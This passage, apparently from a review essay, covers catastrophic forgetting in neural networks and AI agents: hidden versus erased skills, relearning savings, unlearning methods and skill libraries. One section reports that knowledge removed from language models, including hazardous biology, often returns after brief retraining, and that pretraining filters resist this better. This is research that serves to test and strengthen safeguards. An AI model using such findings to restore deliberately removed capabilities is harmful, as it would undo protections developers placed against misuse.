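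The shared direction can move predictions into the right half but can't determine the answer within it, so γ₁ soon falls to about zero, leaving only −sγ₂. γ₂ is negative while the individual parts are wrong, which makes the shift grow, and turns positive when they become right, which makes it shrink. Without normalization the equation is ds/dt = αγ₁, which has no term that shrinks the shift, and in Palit and colleagues' simulations the old facts never returned.

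The equation implies that the collapse should end at a certain stage in learning the new facts, however many steps that takes. Palit and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size in the transformer without feed-forward layers. The low point moved from step 34 to step 100, but the network had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. With fewer new facts to learn, the low point came after the network had learned a larger share of them, as in the simple model.

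### The damage that lasts

Recovery is incomplete partly because the force that reduces the shift fades as the errors on new facts disappear, so some of the shift remains. The output layer also acquires a bias towards the new answers, and nothing removes it. Freezing that layer raised the recovered accuracy in the associative memory from 56% to 61%.

The slow decline that follows has a different cause. The fact-specific parts of any two keys overlap slightly, by a random amount, so learning a new fact moves each old one a little in the new fact's direction. No term in the equations reverses these movements, so they accumulate, and old facts drift towards the answers of the new facts with the most similar keys. When the network got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer for the most similar new key twice as often as the answer for a random one.

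For an agent that trains over many rounds, this erosion matters more than the collapse. Palit and colleagues prevented the collapse in the associative memory by removing the shared direction from every training step, but after 5,000 steps the network recalled 45% of the old facts, compared with 51% without the change. Replay also reduced the collapse more than the erosion. Rehearsing 16 of the 128 old facts raised the lowest accuracy on the others from 17% to 50%, but raised their final accuracy only from 54% to 62%.

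### Removing the shift from a trained network

If a shared shift hides the old facts, subtracting it should reveal them. In the transformer with feed-forward layers, Palit and colleagues averaged the change in answer scores across A's facts and subtracted that average from the scores. When recall was at its lowest, this raised it from 53% to 99%.

They also edited the weights directly. Singular value decomposition splits the change in a weight matrix into simple patterns, each the product of one column and one row of numbers, and ranks them by strength. Early in training, the strongest pattern should contain the shared shift, so they removed that pattern from each matrix in the network's main layers. The table shows recall of old facts at the low point.

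| Network | As trained | Strongest pattern removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Associative memory | 17% | 100% |
| Transformer without feed-forward layers | 12% | 57% |
| Transformer with feed-forward layers | 54% | 100% |
| OLMo 2 1B, trained on invented people | 28% | 77% |

Removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. OLMo 2 1B, a released language model with about a billion weights, knew 87% of 422 real facts before it was trained on new ones. By step 400, it had learned 90% of the new facts, but its recall of the old ones had recovered only to 38%. The edit raised recall of the old facts to 70% but lowered recall of the new ones from 90% to 40%, because the pattern it removed also carried much of what the new facts had in common.

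When the researchers instead taught the model the manufacturers of real products, the old facts never came back without the edit. Recall fell to 55% by step 400, and removing the strongest pattern raised it to 79%. Palit and colleagues argue that a product's type is a clue to its manufacturer, so the shared direction stays useful and training does not reduce it. Most of what an agent learns has such regularities, so its hidden skills may be less likely to return without an edit. However, the two sets of new facts also differ in other ways, and the researchers tested only one released model.

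*A Deafening Silence* reports much less success with a similar idea. Removing the shared part of the output layer's drift after training reversed at most 4.6% of the forgetting. Removing all of the shared drift reduced learning of the new material by 7.7% to 133.6%. The rest of the drift protected old abilities, since removing it multiplied forgetting by 1.6 to 2.4. In that setting, the network had partly adapted to its altered output layer, so undoing only that layer's changes helped little.

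These language-model experiments also concern facts or the loss on ordinary text. A skill such as planning involves many steps and many kinds of input, and a single correction may not recover it.

### Repairs that use the old network

Other repairs reuse more of the network from before the new training. In *Forgetting is Not Erasure*, Chaudhury (2026) joined the early layers of a retrained image classifier to the later layers of its predecessor. He connected them with a "transport key", a small correction that makes the new representations resemble the old ones. He fitted it by passing a few images from the old task through both networks.

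In the main test, a network learned 50 categories of photographs and then 50 others. Its accuracy on the first set fell from 75.0% to 39.2%. The joined network scored 72.1% on that set, recovering 92% of the loss. The table shows how recovery depends on where the two networks were joined.

| Last stage from the retrained network | Accuracy without a key | Accuracy with a key | Loss recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
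| 1 | 39.0% | 72.1% | 92% |
| 2 | 37.4% | 64.7% | 71% |
| 3 | 28.5% | 46.4% | 50% |
| 4 | 39.2% | 38.6% | −2% |

Chaudhury concludes that much of the skill survives in a form the later layers can't use. But in the first row, the predecessor supplies most of the network, including the layers most specific to the old task. In the last row, it supplies only the output layer, and the key recovers nothing. The result therefore shows that the early layers remained usable. That might also be true of a network that had never learned the old categories, but Chaudhury didn't test one. The key made almost no difference in a small transformer, where the joined network scored 54.1% without a key and 54.2% with one.

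In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) repair language models without further training, using only the weights from before and after fine-tuning. They split the change in each table of weights into patterns, as Palit and colleagues do, but keep the strong patterns and delete the weak ones. They reason that the new task produces a few strong patterns, while random variation between batches leaves many weak ones that can damage other abilities. For a square table, they keep patterns more than about 2.86 times as strong as the median, a threshold from the statistics of noisy matrices.

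They fine-tuned two models, with 3 and 4 billion weights, separately on each of seven tasks and gave every resulting model nine unrelated tests. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least 3 points and 55 rose by at least 3. The table compares their repair with plain averaging of the old and new weights.

| | Abro and Tahir's method | Averaging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Damage repaired | 80.9% | 76.3% |
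| Gains on unrelated tests kept | 73.1% | 55.8% |
| Accuracy on the new task kept | 97.3% | 97.5% |

In the worst case, medical training cut a model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 93.0% to 1.1%. The repair recovered 88% of that loss, which puts accuracy at about 82%.

Deleting the strongest pattern restores old facts in one study, but deleting the weak ones restores old abilities in the other. Timing may explain part of this apparent contradiction. Palit and colleagues found that the strongest pattern closely matched the shared shift at the low point, but much less so later, when the network had learned the new facts. Abro and Tahir repair models after fine-tuning is complete, when the strong patterns may mostly hold the new skill.

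Their method is also weak evidence that the fine-tuned model still stored the old abilities. It restores the original weights and adds only part of the change from fine-tuning, so the missing information could have come from the original weights. It does show that one set of weights can hold most of the old abilities and nearly all of the new one. The models therefore had enough capacity for both, but ordinary fine-tuning didn't find those weights.

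### What an agent needs to regain access

An agent acts through its network's outputs, so a hidden skill is as useless to it as a missing one until something restores access. Each way of restoring access has its own requirements.

| Remedy | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| A different prompt | Someone, or the agent itself, to find wording that works |
| A new output layer | Labelled examples of the old task |
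| A transport key | Examples of the old task and the later layers of the old network |
| Deleting patterns from the weight change | A copy of the old weights |
| More training on the new material | Nothing from the old task, but recovery is partial and depends on the new material |

An agent can try different prompts on its own if it can tell that a skill is missing. The other remedies require changing the network, which usually only its developers can do.

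Reinforcement learning is also unlikely to uncover a hidden skill by itself, because it can't reward actions that the agent never tries. Meanwhile, training continues to erode the skill. In the associative memory, removing the shared part of the weight change restored every old fact when done at the low point of the collapse, but only 91% of them when done after about 1,000 steps.

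## How quickly lost or deliberately removed skills return

A developer would normally try to restore a lost skill by retraining on the old task first, because this doesn't require a copy of the old network, as most direct edits to the weights do. Forgetting is a serious limit only if that retraining takes a lot of data or compute.

### Relearning as a measurement

Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced this way of measuring memory in 1885, with himself as the only subject. *Multitask Learning Via Interleaving* (Mayo, Scott et al., 2023) reports that he practised lists of 12 to 36 random syllables and counted how often he had to go through a list before he could recite it. He forgot the lists from one day to the next, but relearned them faster each day.

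Researchers measure how quickly a neural network regains a skill by counting the training steps or examples it needs to reach a fixed score, then comparing that count with the number needed by a similar network that never had the skill.

*Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for speech recognition. The researchers were interested in children adopted abroad, who lose their first language but can later relearn its sounds unusually fast. They trained networks of 109 million weights on German speech for 8,400 steps, then switched abruptly to French. After 4,000 steps of French, they connected the network's listening layers to a saved copy of its German output layers. The combined network predicted the next piece of a German sentence correctly 25.9% of the time, about the same as when the output layers received shuffled audio (25.4%).

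When Plantinga and colleagues returned to German, these networks reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than networks that had learned only French. They needed 12.8% fewer steps than networks that had learned English and then French. If the French-only network takes 1,000 steps, the others take

German, then French: 1,000 × (1 − 0.143) = 857 steps

English, then French: 857 ÷ (1 − 0.128) = 983 steps

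Compared with the French-only network, savings are 0.143, or 143 steps. Early training in English, which is related to German, accounts for 17 of those steps, leaving 126 that depend on the German training itself. The network therefore had to repeat about 87% of the work, so by the definition used here its German was mostly erased, despite the paper's title.

The setup may have made the loss unusually severe. Plantinga and colleagues stopped the German training early, when the network still got 13.8% of words wrong, compared with about 6% after full training. The output units that had represented German word pieces were also reused for French ones. The surviving knowledge was mainly in the layers nearest the input, which respond to basic features of sound. Replacing those layers with ones from a French-only network shrank the advantage more than replacing any others.

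### Why relearning some items revives others

In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) trained a small network on 100 random input-output pairs until it had learned them all. They then trained it on five new pairs, which damaged its memory of the old ones. When they retrained it on 50 of the old pairs, its performance on the other 50 at first improved almost as fast as on the retrained pairs. The same happened when they retrained it on only ten. Because the pairs were random, the network couldn't have inferred the other pairs from the retrained ones.

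The explanation is that every pair depends on many of the same weights. Retraining on a few pairs pushes those weights back towards their old values, which also helps the rest. The two-weight network described earlier shows this in miniature. Suppose it has found weights that solve both task A and task B, and something then moves the weights a distance s in a random direction. The average squared error on each task is s²/2. Retraining on A removes the part of the movement that lies along A's input, and the average squared error on B falls to

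(s²/2) × sin² t

where t is the angle between the two inputs. At 45 degrees, retraining on A alone halves the error on B. At 90 degrees it has no effect. These are averages, and for some movements retraining on A makes B worse.

Hinton and Plaut worked out the size of the effect for a network without hidden units whose inputs are random strings of zeros and ones. At the start of retraining, practising one pair improves any other by a quarter as much, on average, as practising that other pair directly. If m pairs are in the retraining set, the improvement in a pair outside the set, relative to one inside it, is

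0.25m ÷ (1 + 0.25(m − 1)) = m ÷ (m + 3)

This is 0.94 for 50 pairs and 0.77 for ten. The benefit to the other pairs shrinks as retraining continues.

They also proposed a way to get old memories back without losing new ones. Each connection in their network had a slow weight and a fast one, and the network used the sum of the two. The fast weights learned quickly but shrank by 1% after every update. Retraining on a few old pairs could therefore temporarily bring back the old memories through the fast weights, and the new memories returned when those weights faded.

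Relearning doesn't always help the remaining items. Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, prove that it harms them, on average, if the network forgot because all its weights shrank towards zero. Suppose the weights in the two-weight network shrink to a fraction r of their old values. Retraining on A then changes the output on B by (1 − r) × d × cos t, where d is A's target. If the two targets are unrelated, this change is as likely to be in the wrong direction as the right one, and it adds

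(1 − r)² × d² × cos² t

to the average squared error on B. After a random movement, by contrast, the errors on A and B tend to go together when their inputs are similar, so correcting one helps correct the other.

Weight decay shrinks weights in this way, but only by about 0.01% in a typical short reinforcement learning run. Interference causes most of the damage in such runs, as it did in Hinton and Plaut's network, so an agent's lost skills have some chance of returning together.

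People sometimes show the same effect. *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* describes an experiment in which volunteers learned the letter positions on a scrambled keyboard and partly forgot them. Relearning some of the positions improved their memory of the others. Stone and Jupp caution that other studies have not found this benefit, and that showing people part of a list can make the rest harder to recall.

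### Networks that return to an old task

Mayo and colleagues looked for Ebbinghaus's effect in image recognition. They split ten categories of small photographs into two tasks of five and trained a network on the tasks alternately, for up to 15 passes through the data at a time. Accuracy on each task dropped while the network trained on the other. When a task came back, the network regained its earlier accuracy much faster than it had first reached it, and recovery became faster with each round.

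The network eventually learned both tasks, but this took more than twice as much training as either task alone. As its errors became smaller, each round of training changed the weights less and did less damage to the other task. Giving each task its own output layer made recovery easier, because that layer stayed unchanged while the other task was in training and the network only had to repair the shared layers. Mayo and colleagues compared relearning with learning from scratch, so general features learned from the other task may explain part of the difference.

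Forgetting may slow with practice. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) copied a network after it had trained on its first task between one and nine times, then trained each copy only on a new task and tracked its accuracy on the first. According to the paper's subtitle, networks "forget to forget". If the same holds for agents, the skills they need most regularly will take the least training to regain, but a skill they have used only once won't benefit.

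*A context-free model of savings in motor learning* trained 40 networks, each with 128 hidden units, to move a simulated arm with six muscles towards a target. The networks then learned, over 3,200 batches, to reach straight while a force pushed the arm sideways. They next trained for 10,000 batches without the force, which brought the arm's path back to within 0.1 mm of the original. When the force returned, the networks made smaller errors from the start and adapted faster than they had the first time, even though no input indicated whether the force was on.

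Two further tests support the idea that the networks had kept something specific. Networks that had first learned to resist a force in the opposite direction showed no savings and started with larger errors than untrained networks. The experimenters also found a lasting shift in hidden-unit activity just before each movement. Pushing the activity further in that direction increased savings, and pushing it the other way reduced or eliminated them.

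Larger networks were more likely to show savings. About 80% of networks with 256 hidden units did, while the share among networks with fewer than 32 hidden units could fall almost to the 50% expected by chance.

Gupta and Noelle (2005), in *The Role of Neurocomputational Principles in Skill Savings*, likewise found that larger networks retained arm movements better. They taught a network one sequence of arm positions and then another. With 25 hidden units, its error on the first sequence rose to 63% of an untrained network's error, while with 1,000 units it rose to only 28%. They call this savings, but they measured performance without any retraining rather than the speed of relearning. They note that the two measures usually agree, but later research on hidden skills shows that the measures can differ widely.

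### What unlearning methods do

Developers sometimes want a model to forget private or copyrighted text, or knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Retraining from scratch without the material would be very expensive, so researchers have developed unlearning methods that alter the finished model.

The simplest method reverses ordinary training on the unwanted material while continuing it on material the model should keep:

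L = −L_forget + α × L_retain

Lowering L raises the loss on the unwanted material, and α sets how strongly the method protects everything else. Some other methods disrupt the network's internal values whenever a prompt concerns the unwanted topic, and others train the model on wrong answers.

Unlearning is a demanding test of whether knowledge stays in the weights, because its purpose is to remove that knowledge. Other kinds of training can be more destructive, though, because developers usually keep the changes from unlearning small to preserve the rest of the model. Training on a long series of new tasks has no such restriction and may move the weights much further.

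### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Like Zheng and colleagues, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested a model on facts that the retraining didn't include. They used unlearning methods on Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion weights, to remove sets of facts such as the years of historical events. They then retrained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others that nobody could infer from those. Their measure was

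recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method tested, as long as the unlearning had done little damage to other abilities. Most of the facts were therefore hidden rather than erased. Lucky guesses inflate the figure somewhat. If the original model scores 70% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 62%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the model has regained about 81% of its original lead over guessing.

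To check that the test could find hidden facts, Deeb and Roger built a model that was certain to contain some. They taught it random birthdays by updating only the first half of its layers, then trained it to suppress them by updating only the second half. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays quickly brought it back to 83%.

The result was different for birthdays that Deeb and Roger had added to an ordinary model by fine-tuning all its layers. Two of the three unlearning methods kept the recovery rate below 35%, not far above chance. Those methods had either removed most of the facts or hidden them in a way that the test couldn't undo. Deeb and Roger suspect that what a model learns in fine-tuning is relatively superficial and easy to reverse.

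Skills that an agent gains in post-training may be less durable than the general abilities it gained in pretraining, so evidence from pretrained facts could make forgetting look more reversible than it is. But Deeb and Roger tested only one set of fine-tuned facts.

### When removal becomes permanent

Xu, Yue and colleagues looked for the point at which removed knowledge stops coming back in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025). In one experiment, they carried out a series of requests to remove text, including scientific abstracts and code, from Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights. They then briefly retrained it on all the removed text. The table shows accuracy before removal, after removal and after retraining for the simplest removal method, with no protection for other text.

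| Learning rate and number of requests | Removed text | Other text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.000003, 100 requests | 78.9% → 16.8% → 80.8% | 65.5% → 14.4% → 65.2% |
| 0.000005, 100 requests | 78.9% → 9.1% → 80.0% | 65.5% → 6.2% → 65.0% |
| 0.00003, 6 requests | 78.9% → 36.3% → 70.5% | 65.5% → 36.1% → 58.7% |
| 0.00003, 100 requests | 78.9% → 0.0% → 2.1% | 65.5% → 0.0% → 1.8% |

The recovery on removed text is weak evidence that the model had kept it, because the retraining supplied the same text again. The last column gives stronger evidence. In the second row, accuracy on the other text rose from 6.2% to 65.0%, although the retraining data contained none of it. Brief training on different text could hardly have taught the model so much, so most of that ability must have survived. As in Hinton and Plaut's network, retraining on some of what was lost also helped restore the rest.

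A score near zero is a poor guide to whether knowledge will return. The models in the second and fourth rows both looked badly damaged after removal, but only the one in the second row recovered. Xu and colleagues could predict this difference from how far the models' internal representations had moved. On their scale, the average movement was 12 for the model that recovered and 133 for the one that didn't.

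A more selective method changed only the weights that mattered most to the removed text. It cut accuracy on that text from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining raised it only to 31.5%. Accuracy on other text fell from 65.5% to 51.4%. These results may not show targeted erasure, because the retraining used unrelated data. In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues retrained on removed text, and as little as 10% of it restored performance. They therefore describe the loss as only seemingly irreversible.

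### Unlearning methods from 2026

Newer methods make removed knowledge harder to recover. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applies Deeb and Roger's test to a method that also alters the weaker patterns in a model's internal representations. Among models that had forgotten equally much before retraining, those treated with the new method recovered less on both sets of facts. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that facts return rapidly after three common methods and more slowly after its own. Models treated with its method are still less resistant to retraining than a model trained again without the material.

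Removal that scores well on ordinary tests may not last. In *BLADE* (2026), an AI judge scored how well eight methods removed facts from a model with 3 billion weights while preserving its other abilities. The paper's own method scored 0.97 on one version of the test, and the next best scored 0.83. Both scores fell after a single pass of training on the removed facts.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (September 2026) gave many unlearned versions of four models the same amount of retraining. Sixteen versions regained more than 5 percentage points of accuracy on the removed material. Unlearning had substantially changed 14 of them without wrecking them. Versions that unlearning had barely changed regained almost nothing because they had lost little. Three wrecked versions of Llama 3.1 8B regained at most 1.2 points.

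One severely damaged model did improve, but the paper attributes this to a partial recovery of the whole model rather than the return of specific knowledge. Tests of relearning should therefore also measure unrelated abilities, since a general recovery can look like the return of a hidden skill.

### Models that never had the knowledge

Models that never learned the material do acquire it slowly, as we would expect if it had been erased. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out text on potentially dangerous biology. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text, whereas earlier safeguards, applied to finished models, typically failed within a few hundred steps. Filtering did not measurably harm unrelated abilities.

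This contrast strengthens the case that most unlearned models still contain what they seem to have lost. If they didn't, they should relearn it about as slowly as the filtered models. Even so, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion on which O'Brien and colleagues trained each model, so a model can learn a narrow body of knowledge from far less data than its full training used.

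Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. The larger drawback is that developers have to filter before pretraining, and must start again if they later want to remove something else. The strictest filter also discarded more than 8% of the documents, many of them presumably harmless, because O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

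Distillation trains one network to reproduce another's outputs. Lee and colleagues (2025) found that removal lasts longer if developers distil an unlearned model into a new network, though this requires additional training. The new network learns from the old model's outputs, so it is less likely to inherit knowledge that those outputs don't reveal. Developers who distil an agent into a new model could unintentionally remove its hidden skills in the same way.

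### Facts and skills

Most unlearning research concerns facts. Thomas Kwa, in a comment on *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (scasper, 2023), points out that a language model's coding ability is more than a list of facts. He suggests a separate category for "algorithms for doing things".

Deeb and Roger say that their test doesn't cover skills such as coding. A model can't work out one person's birthday from another's, but retraining it on some programming problems teaches it to solve others, whether or not it had kept the skill. To test whether a skill was kept, researchers instead need a comparison network, as in Plantinga and colleagues' experiment.

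The experiments on skills give mixed results. The simulated arms regained their resistance to a sideways force faster than they first learned it, and the image networks recovered quickly, but the speech networks saved only about 13% of the work. In Wołczyk and colleagues' experiments with a robot arm, earlier training on the later stages of a task sometimes brought no benefit. Xu and colleagues also tried to remove mathematical reasoning from a model with 7 billion weights and report a pattern similar to the one for text. None of these experiments measures savings for a long task that combines many abilities, such as repairing software.

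An agent probably retains some parts of a skill like writing database queries better than others. Other tasks also involve reading requests and planning steps, so the agent keeps practicing those abilities. The exact syntax of an unusual query language is closer to a set of facts, and the agent may have to relearn it even when it has kept everything else.

### When an agent needs the skill at once

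Fast relearning makes forgetting less costly only if someone can retrain the agent before it needs the skill. Let r be the cost of relearning, including any delay. As before, p is the chance that the agent will need the skill, g is what it gains from having it, and c is the cost of keeping it. An agent that can relearn on demand should keep the skill only if

p × min(g, r) > c

because it never needs to spend more on relearning than the skill is worth. In the earlier example, an agent with a 2% chance of meeting a German contract worth 100 units should give up as many as 2 units to keep its German. If it could relearn German for 10 units, it should give up no more than 0.2. If it has no way to relearn German in time, the limit is 2 units again.

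Even with high savings, relearning can take too long to be useful during a job. With savings of 0.9, the agent in the earlier example still needed 100 steps to relearn database queries, or 6,400 examples at 64 per step. An agent halfway through a job may have only its current task as an example, with no correct answer to learn from.

An agent can relearn a skill through reinforcement learning without being shown correct answers, but only if it sometimes succeeds. If its success rate has fallen to one in 1,000, it needs about 1,000 attempts on average to succeed once. Relearning from demonstrations can therefore be quick even when relearning from rewards barely starts.

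An agent with too few examples of a lost skill might recover it by practising related skills. Hinton and Plaut recovered 90 memories by retraining on ten others, so an agent that has saved examples of a few old tasks might also recover some skills for which it has none. It could also make up tasks whose results it can check automatically, such as writing a query and seeing whether the database accepts it. Neither approach works if the agent's weights are frozen.

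Putting the missing material in the prompt requires no training, but it doesn't always work. After Xu and colleagues' models had lost ability broadly, five worked examples from the removed material failed to restore it, even in models that later recovered through retraining. But O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use biological information they had never learned when it appeared in the prompt, because their general abilities were intact and they could still read and apply the text.

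## Skills stored outside the weights

An agent with frozen weights can still gain skills by saving the methods it works out as notes or programs. When a similar task comes up, a search finds the saved entry, and the agent reads the note in its prompt or runs the program. Training can't overwrite these files, but the agent may fail to find the one it needs or may follow one that is wrong.

### Voyager, an early skill library

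*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools from them. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's situation, then writes a program to carry it out. The next prompt includes error messages and reports from the game, which GPT-4 uses to correct the program. GPT-4 also judges, in a separate prompt, whether the task succeeded. If it did, the agent saves the program in a library. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task.

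Each program has a short description, which an embedding model turns into a list of numbers. Descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. For a new task, the agent turns its plan into the same kind of list, finds the five programs whose lists are closest, and adds those programs to the prompt. New programs can call old ones, so the agent can build complex skills from simple ones.

Voyager found 63 kinds of item in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the earlier agents in the comparison. Without the library, its discoveries levelled off in the later rounds. Wang and colleagues also put the agent in a new world with no possessions and gave it four unfamiliar tasks. The table shows the average number of rounds it needed for each task over three attempts.

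| Task | With the library | Without the library |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 (one attempt failed) |
| Golden sword | 18 | 30 |
| Lava bucket | 21 | 27 |
| Compass | 18 | 26 |

AutoGPT, a different agent, completed none of these four tasks on its own. With Voyager's library, it completed three of them at least once, so copying files transferred some skills from one agent to another.

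Wang and colleagues say that the library alleviates catastrophic forgetting, but they never trained GPT-4, so catastrophic forgetting could not have occurred in their experiment. The experiment shows that an agent can accumulate skills without training. The programs also relied on ready-made commands for controlling the character, so Voyager never had to learn the movements.

### Written skills in current agents

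Many agents now use a standard format in which a skill is a folder with a file of instructions and sometimes scripts or examples. The agent first reads only each skill's name and description, then opens the rest if the skill looks useful.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested such folders on 87 tasks with 18 combinations of model and agent software. Skills written by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was 28.8 percentage points in natural science but only 9.7 in mathematics, probably because pretraining covers mathematical methods better.

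When three of the agents wrote their own skills before starting each task, their success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Sometimes an agent never opened the skills it had written, and sometimes it had confidently written wrong instructions. Writing the skills also took effort away from the task.

Testing the skills makes a large difference. In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent tried out a skill, studied its failures, revised the skill and submitted each revision to an independent reviewer. On 83 tasks from the same benchmark, the success rate was 60.7% with these skills and 56.4% with skills written by people. However, the method needs automatically scored practice tasks, which an agent in the middle of a job may not have.

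*Dynamic Agent Skills* (Yubo Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, also finds that skill libraries work better when something checks new entries. In one system, removing the check lowered the success rate from 71.1% to 41.1%.

### What happens as a library grows

Xiaoxiao Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, measured how often GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini picked the right skill from a list. Both were right more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. For a library of N skills, the results closely fit

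accuracy = α ÷ (1 + (N/κ)^γ)

where α is the accuracy with a small library, κ is the size at which accuracy has halved, and γ sets how sharply it falls. For GPT-4o, α is about 0.97, κ is 83.5 and γ is 1.56.

Multiplying accuracy by N gives the expected number of skills the agent can find when it needs them. By this formula, the number peaks at about 42 in a library of 120 skills and falls to about 40 in a library of 200. If the formula still held at 400 skills, the agent would find only 31. The number of usable skills can therefore have a ceiling even if the library never loses an entry.

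How many skills a model can choose among reliably depends on how similar the skills are. With 20 clearly different skills, both models always chose correctly. Adding one similar-sounding skill for each original, such as "compute average" beside "calculate sum", lowered accuracy by 7 to 30%. Similar skills interfere with each other in a library, as similar tasks can in a network's weights. Sorting the skills into categories, so that the model picks a category first and then a skill, largely restored accuracy. Both models are now old, and newer ones may handle longer lists.

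*Skill-Use* (2026) finds that agents often fail to open any skill. Performance dropped when the library grew from one skill to ten, then changed little up to 30, and in most of the failures the agent opened no skill. In *SkillsBench*, where agents had only the skills chosen for each task, they usually opened the relevant ones. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that success falls substantially when agents must decide for themselves which skills to load, and falls again when irrelevant skills are available alongside the useful ones.

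Large libraries also need upkeep. *SkillOps* (2026) tests a system that removes broken and redundant skills before the agent searches the library. The experimenters increased the library from 200 to 2,000 skills while raising the share of faulty entries from 15% to 90%. With this maintenance, the agent still succeeded 80.5% of the time at the largest size, over 31 percentage points more than with the next best method. Because size and faults increased together, the test can't show how much harm size alone does.

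In another system that Yubo Li describes, turning off the regular merging and deletion of entries made the library 4.5 times as large and lowered the success rate on travel planning from 35.6% to 31.1%. A library may have to discard some entries to stay useful, as a network with limited capacity may have to discard some of what it has learned.

### Outdated notes and limited context

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested whether agents get better over a series of related jobs. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables have obscure names, and scores more if it uses fewer queries. Halfway through, some names and formats change, so part of what it has learned becomes wrong. The benchmark measures

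gain = (score with memory − score without memory) ÷ (maximum score − score without memory)

Gain is the share of the points an agent missed without memory that it earns with memory, so going from 40 to 55 out of 100 is a gain of 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the prompt, had an average gain of 25.4% across six kinds of work. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept notes instead. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with the full history and 7.8% with notes, but it matched the full history, at 20.2%, with Mem0, a system that extracts and retrieves memories automatically. Agents often stuck with early mistakes even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

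An agent can keep every written skill in its context only while they all fit. These series had tens of jobs, but a working agent might do thousands. If each skill takes 2,000 tokens, 500 skills fill a context of a million tokens. The same context could hold 50-token descriptions of 20,000 skills, but the agent would then have to choose well among them.

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) links each lesson to the record of the job it came from, so an agent can look up missing details and reconsider the advice. This worked better than giving the agent the lessons alone. But every lesson still goes into the first message, so the prompt grows as lessons accumulate.

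Some of the harm comes from notes that an agent should ignore. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) describes agents that act on an outdated fact, such as which airline a user used to fly, even when the current context contains the correct fact. In *The Compliance Trap* (2026), conflicting memories that stayed in the prompt throughout a web task lowered the success of all five models tested.

Deleting old entries would prevent this, but the agent might need the history later. The method in *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) keeps them in storage and hides obsolete ones when the agent answers a question about the present. On tests that required combining old and new facts, it raised accuracy by 11 to 26 points over the better of the existing methods.

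### Skills that are hard to put into words

Instructions for a database query are easy to write down, but a robot gripping a wet glass must make many small adjustments that nobody can fully describe. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) therefore separates breaking tasks into steps, which suits written storage, from movement and quick reactions. A program can store some movements exactly, but it may not adapt to a new situation the way a trained network does.

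*Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) points out that agents can read a clear procedure, seem to understand it and still leave out steps. Its method instead compares records of earlier attempts to extract a pattern in the network's internal values that is associated with doing the task properly. Adding this pattern to those values during a similar task steers the agent's behaviour without changing its weights.

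Another option is to train the agent on its experience, but this brings back forgetting. *Route to Remember* (2026) stores facts about a user in a model's weights and finds that the model recalls recent ones well but loses older ones. The model also can't detect when a fact was never stored. The proposed system answers from the weights, then checks the answer against a text store.

### Saved weights and removable modules

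A skill that training erases from the current model still exists in any copy of the weights saved beforehand. A developer can also store each skill in its own removable LoRA module.

Storing many modules takes much less space than storing many models. At two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes 14 gigabytes, so a thousand copies take 14 terabytes. If each module is 0.8% of that size, as in the earlier example of LoRA, a thousand modules take about 0.1 terabytes.

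The developer can usually restore a skill from any of these stores, but the agent can access the skill only if its software allows it.

| Where the skill is | What the developer can do | What the agent needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A note or program | Give it to any agent that can read or run it | A search that finds it |
| A LoRA module | Attach it to the model it was trained on | Software that attaches it on request |
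| A saved model | Run the old version again | A way to send work to the old version |

An agent that has lost the ability to write database queries could, for instance, send that part of a job to an older version of itself. It would first have to recognize that the older version does the work better.

Combining skills is harder. With two modules attached at once, the network uses

W + U₁V₁ + U₂V₂

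When two modules that were trained separately run together, the second may change the outputs that the first depends on. Interference then returns, even though both modules are stored intact. Using one module at a time avoids this, but a task may need both skills in the same step.

As Yubo Li notes, modules also become obsolete with the model they were made for. Text can move to a new model, but it may not work as well there. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites a case in which one model's memory made another perform worse than it did with no memory.

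### Is the lack of lasting learning a bottleneck?

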